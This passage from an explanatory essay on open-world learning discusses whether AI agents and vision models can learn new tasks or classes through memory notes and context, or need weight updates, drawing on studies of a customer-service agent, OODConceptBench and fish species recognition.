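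The agent learned more from corrections than from being told only whether it had succeeded or failed, but it retained the lessons less reliably. With corrections, Mistral Large failed 35% of the time on its next attempt at a task it had just completed, compared with 12% without them. Frozen weights prevent catastrophic forgetting in the network, but an agent can still fail to find a note or apply the wrong one.

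One objection is that the notes just store the answers, since the agent meets every task four times and a correction contains the full solution. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time and that the notes also help another model. This shows that the notes can be used in a new conversation about the same task, but not that they help with a new task.

Tablan and colleagues' data suggest that the notes didn't help with new tasks on this benchmark. By the end of the first round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round success was about the same as without notes. They think this is because the tasks are largely unrelated. The ecologists' equivalent would be an agent that learns to recognise one badger at one camera, with no evidence yet on whether it can recognise badgers elsewhere.

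The feedback was also always correct and immediate, which is rarely true in a real bank. Each condition ran only once, and the three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The comparison is still useful because the version without notes could search all the policy documents, so it shows that written feedback can add something that searching existing documents doesn't.

The agent does part of what Liu and colleagues want from a self-initiated learner, since it writes and reuses its own lessons without an engineer. But it doesn't have to detect that a task is new. The system reminds it to search its memory in every conversation, and it receives feedback after every task, whether or not the task was unfamiliar.

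### Do the weights have to change too?

If models keep improving and their memories keep growing, explicit open-world learning might become unnecessary. A broad model would already recognize most classes, and people or documents could supply the rest in its context. Tablan and colleagues' results support the idea of supplying classes in context, and adding a name to CLIP's list is far simpler than adding a class to a conventional network. Leaving the weights unchanged also avoids retraining, the risk of forgetting and new safety tests after each update.

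Luo and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from OODConceptBench. They suggest that better recognition of unfamiliar concepts may require models and training methods designed for it, not just general updates. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't test such a method. The gains from SigLIP to SigLIP2 also suggest that general updates can help quite a lot.

The fish pictures allow a more direct comparison between adding context and changing the model's weights. Khan and colleagues used three image-matching models to select ten likely species for each picture, then gave Qwen2.5-VL written descriptions of those species. Accuracy on the frequent species rose only from 6.2% to 7.1%. Training on labelled fish pictures, which changed the model's weights, raised it to 37.0%.

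That comparison wasn't entirely fair to putting information in the context. The matching models were themselves poor at identifying fish, so the right description was probably often missing from the ten. Descriptions also contain different information from pictures, and Khan and colleagues didn't try putting labelled pictures in the context. The 37.0% doesn't cover species with only one or two pictures, which they left out of training and which are the closest thing in the collection to novel classes.

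Better documents might not have been enough, and another of their tests explains why. They showed Qwen2.5-VL pictures of fish and asked whether each fish belonged to a named species. The model answered yes 56% of the time when the name was right and 65% of the time when it was the name of a similar species. A note that one species has an extra fin ray doesn't help if the model can't count fin rays in the picture.

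Whether the weights have to change therefore depends largely on what the frozen network can already distinguish. If its features separate badgers from boar, a name, a few examples or a running average like the one PLDA keeps may be enough. If they don't, a longer list or a better memory won't help, and engineers have to train the network or replace it. To test this, the ecologists can label a few dozen pictures of each animal, train a simple classifier on the frozen features and check it on pictures from other visits.

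A network that separates the two animals perfectly still doesn't perform the first step of open-world learning, which is detecting that an input belongs to no known class. If the ecologists have CLIP choose among deer, fox and boar, a person or a program still has to detect that the badger is none of them.
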